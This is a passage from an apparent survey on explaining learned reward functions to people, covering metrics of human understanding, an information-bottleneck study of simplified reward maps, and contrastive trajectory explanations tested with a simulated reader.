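Some explanations may help only in combination. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars that split the agent's predicted future reward into types, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

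### Scoring a person's understanding

To compare explanations, researchers need a score for how well someone has understood a reward. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, tested four candidate measures on people. The results fell into two groups, one reflecting whether a person knows which features matter and the other whether they can work out what to do. Later experiments used one measure from each group.

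For the first, *feature ranking*, people put the features in order of importance. The researchers break this order into pairs and compare it with the true order:

score = pairs in both orders / pairs in either order

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, which gives the pairs A > B, A > C and B > C. Someone who answers A, C, B gets the first two pairs right but reverses the third to C > B. Two pairs appear in both orders and four appear in at least one, so the score is 0.5.

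For the second, *best demonstration*, people carry out the task as well as they can under the reward they think they have been told about:

score = 1 − (best return − person's return) / (best return − worst return)

All three returns use the reward being explained. If the best path through a grid earns 3, the worst earns −5 and the person's path earns 1, the person's regret is 2 out of a possible 8, and the score is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. This measure therefore evaluates a human reader much as earlier tests evaluated a retrained policy.

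### How much detail to keep

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used both measures to study what people lose when a reward is simplified. They grouped situations and gave each group one reward, as the leaves of a reward tree do. This reduces the number of different reward values, whereas output sparsity reduces the number of non-zero ones.

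Two numbers describe each grouping. *Complexity* is how much information, in bits, the group gives about the situation. Two groups of equal size give 1 bit, and eight give 3. *Distortion* is the average squared error in a person's estimate of the reward when they know only the group. Suppose four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Pairing the two highest and the two lowest gives group averages of 0.9 and 0.1, so every error is 0.1 and the distortion is 0.01. Pairing 1 with 0.2 and 0.8 with 0 gives averages of 0.6 and 0.4, so every error is 0.4 and the distortion is 0.16, although the complexity is still 1 bit.

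The *information bottleneck* method finds good groupings automatically. It chooses the groups Z that maximise

I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

where X is the situation, Y is its reward, and I is the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. The first term favours groups that predict the reward well, and the second penalises complexity. A larger β produces fewer, coarser groups.

Sanneman and colleagues also needed groupings that were equally complex but less faithful. They produced these by using the same method to predict something other than reward. In a 5 × 5 grid, for example, it predicted each square's horizontal position, which divided the grid into vertical strips.

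The study recruited people online for two tasks. In the first, people crossed a grid and tried to collect as much reward as possible. One grid had a single best square, with rewards falling steadily around it, and the other had random rewards. In the second task, people collected coloured samples along a path, and the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained, either smoothly or in steps. Each person saw two heat maps with between one and eight groups. The analysis covered 45 people per task, and the table gives rank correlations.

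| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, falling steadily | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | weak (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | weak (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood the reward less well as distortion rose. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, but it became significant in both tasks when the researchers combined the two rewards and allowed for differences between people.

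A correlation of −0.97 across 45 people is remarkably strong. Ranking scores must have depended mostly on which map people received and very little on how well they read it. Someone with a map of vertical strips probably read the strips correctly but scored low because the strips had little to do with the reward. With maps this small, unfaithfulness to the reward seems to have limited understanding more than poor reading did.

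The level of the ranking scores is harder to interpret than their decline, because the fitted score for a map with no distortion was only about 0.35 in both tasks. Someone who ranked features at random, without ties, would average at least a third under the published formula.

The best-demonstration scores are easier to interpret. In the grid task, the fitted score was close to 1 without distortion and fell to about 0.58 at a distortion of 0.2. In the colour task, distortion had no significant effect. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that some people found the best path by luck even when their map was useless. They also note that the heat map lay on the grid itself in the grid task, whereas people in the colour task had to look up each sample's colour in a separate chart.

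That extra step may also have been tiring. In the fitted models, workload for a map with zero complexity was 80 in the grid task and 156 in the colour task. Within the grid task, complexity would have to rise by about 2.3 bits, roughly the difference between one group and five equal groups, to increase workload by the same amount. This suggests that where an explanation appears can matter as much as how long it is, although the tasks also differed in other ways and similar colours are hard to tell apart.

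The largest of these maps had eight groups, fewer than half the 17 leaves in the best tree for chasing a jet. Sanneman and colleagues warn that their exact method of finding groups may not scale to larger tasks. They also suspect that workload doesn't always fall as explanations get simpler, because a very coarse one may be hard to interpret. They propose simplified explanations of language model rewards as future work.

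### Contrasting trajectories and a simulated reader

Wehner and colleagues explain a reward by choosing informative examples instead of simplifying it. Each example shows two short trajectories that start in the same state and then diverge, with the average reward of each. Unlike a plain video of an agent, these examples let the viewer connect a difference in behaviour with a difference in reward.

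The method was tested on a gridworld representing a burning building. The true reward was 10 for rescuing each of seven people and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. AIRL learned a reward network from 1,000 expert trajectories, and the explanations describe this network.

A good pair should satisfy six criteria:

- the two rewards differ a lot
- the trajectories are otherwise similar
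- the pair differs from those already shown
- it starts at a moment when the choice of action matters
- the alternative is something an agent trained on this reward might do
- both trajectories are short

The criteria conflict because long and dissimilar trajectories tend to have the largest differences in reward. Wehner and colleagues therefore combine the criteria in a weighted total. Their more thorough method searches alternatives from each state of a recorded episode and keeps the pair with the highest total. A faster method departs from the recording for three steps and then lets the trained policy continue. The search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for the faster method. Trajectories from the search averaged just under three steps.

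The researchers used a small neural network as a simulated reader instead of a person. It received 46 measurements of each trajectory, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the extinguisher. It learned from 800 pairs of trajectories to predict each trajectory's average reward and the difference between the two. The researchers then calculated the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards on new pairs.

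The simulated reader did best with pairs from the thorough search and much worse with random pairs. Its correlations still did not exceed 0.60, so it accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too few examples and information lost in the 46 measurements. The learned reward was also noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike.

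They repeated the test with a linear reader, which could learn only one weight per measurement. Its correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4, and it learned more from the faster method's pairs than from the thorough search's. This suggests that a list of weights on these 46 measurements, though easy to read, would have been a poor summary of the learned reward. The evidence is indirect, though, because the linear reader learned only from the selected pairs, and fitting the weights directly to the reward network might have worked better.

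A neural network is a doubtful substitute for a person here. A person would need almost seven hours to study 800 pairs at 30 seconds each, and the network can track 46 measurements at once. Giving more weight to short trajectories barely helped the network and sometimes made it slightly worse, but Wehner and colleagues caution against concluding that people don't need short explanations, since people can draw inferences about only a few features at a time. Simulated readers are therefore least reliable for judging whether simplicity helps. The researchers call for a study with people and tests on more than one learned reward.

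### Understanding a reward and finding its faults

People mostly read a learned reward to check whether it is right. The heat map experiment measured whether people could reproduce a reward, but they didn't have to judge whether it was the right one. Checking a reward also requires knowing what it should have been, as with the decision tree for CartPole.

In the kitchen example, anyone can understand the simplified reward "number of cups cleaned". Because it is only one line, a careful reader might easily notice that it doesn't discourage breakages. But the original reward does penalise them, so the reader might wrongly blame the original for a fault in the simplification. Readers can also miss a real fault in the original if the simplification leaves it out. A good experiment would plant faults in some original rewards and leave others sound, then count the faults that readers missed and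 the false alarms.

Two studies from 2025 address checking more directly, though neither depends on people reading a simplified reward. One of them, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), examines how people judge from demonstrations whether an agent's behaviour has improved after an update based on their feedback. Such updates can leave an agent no better or even worse.

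*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* to measure how well a reward matches a person's preferences. It compares the person's ranking of different behaviours with the ranking that the reward produces. The person only has to know which behaviour they prefer, so the reward can be as complex as a neural network. A low coefficient shows that the rankings disagree, but finding which part of the reward caused the disagreement still requires inspecting the reward itself.
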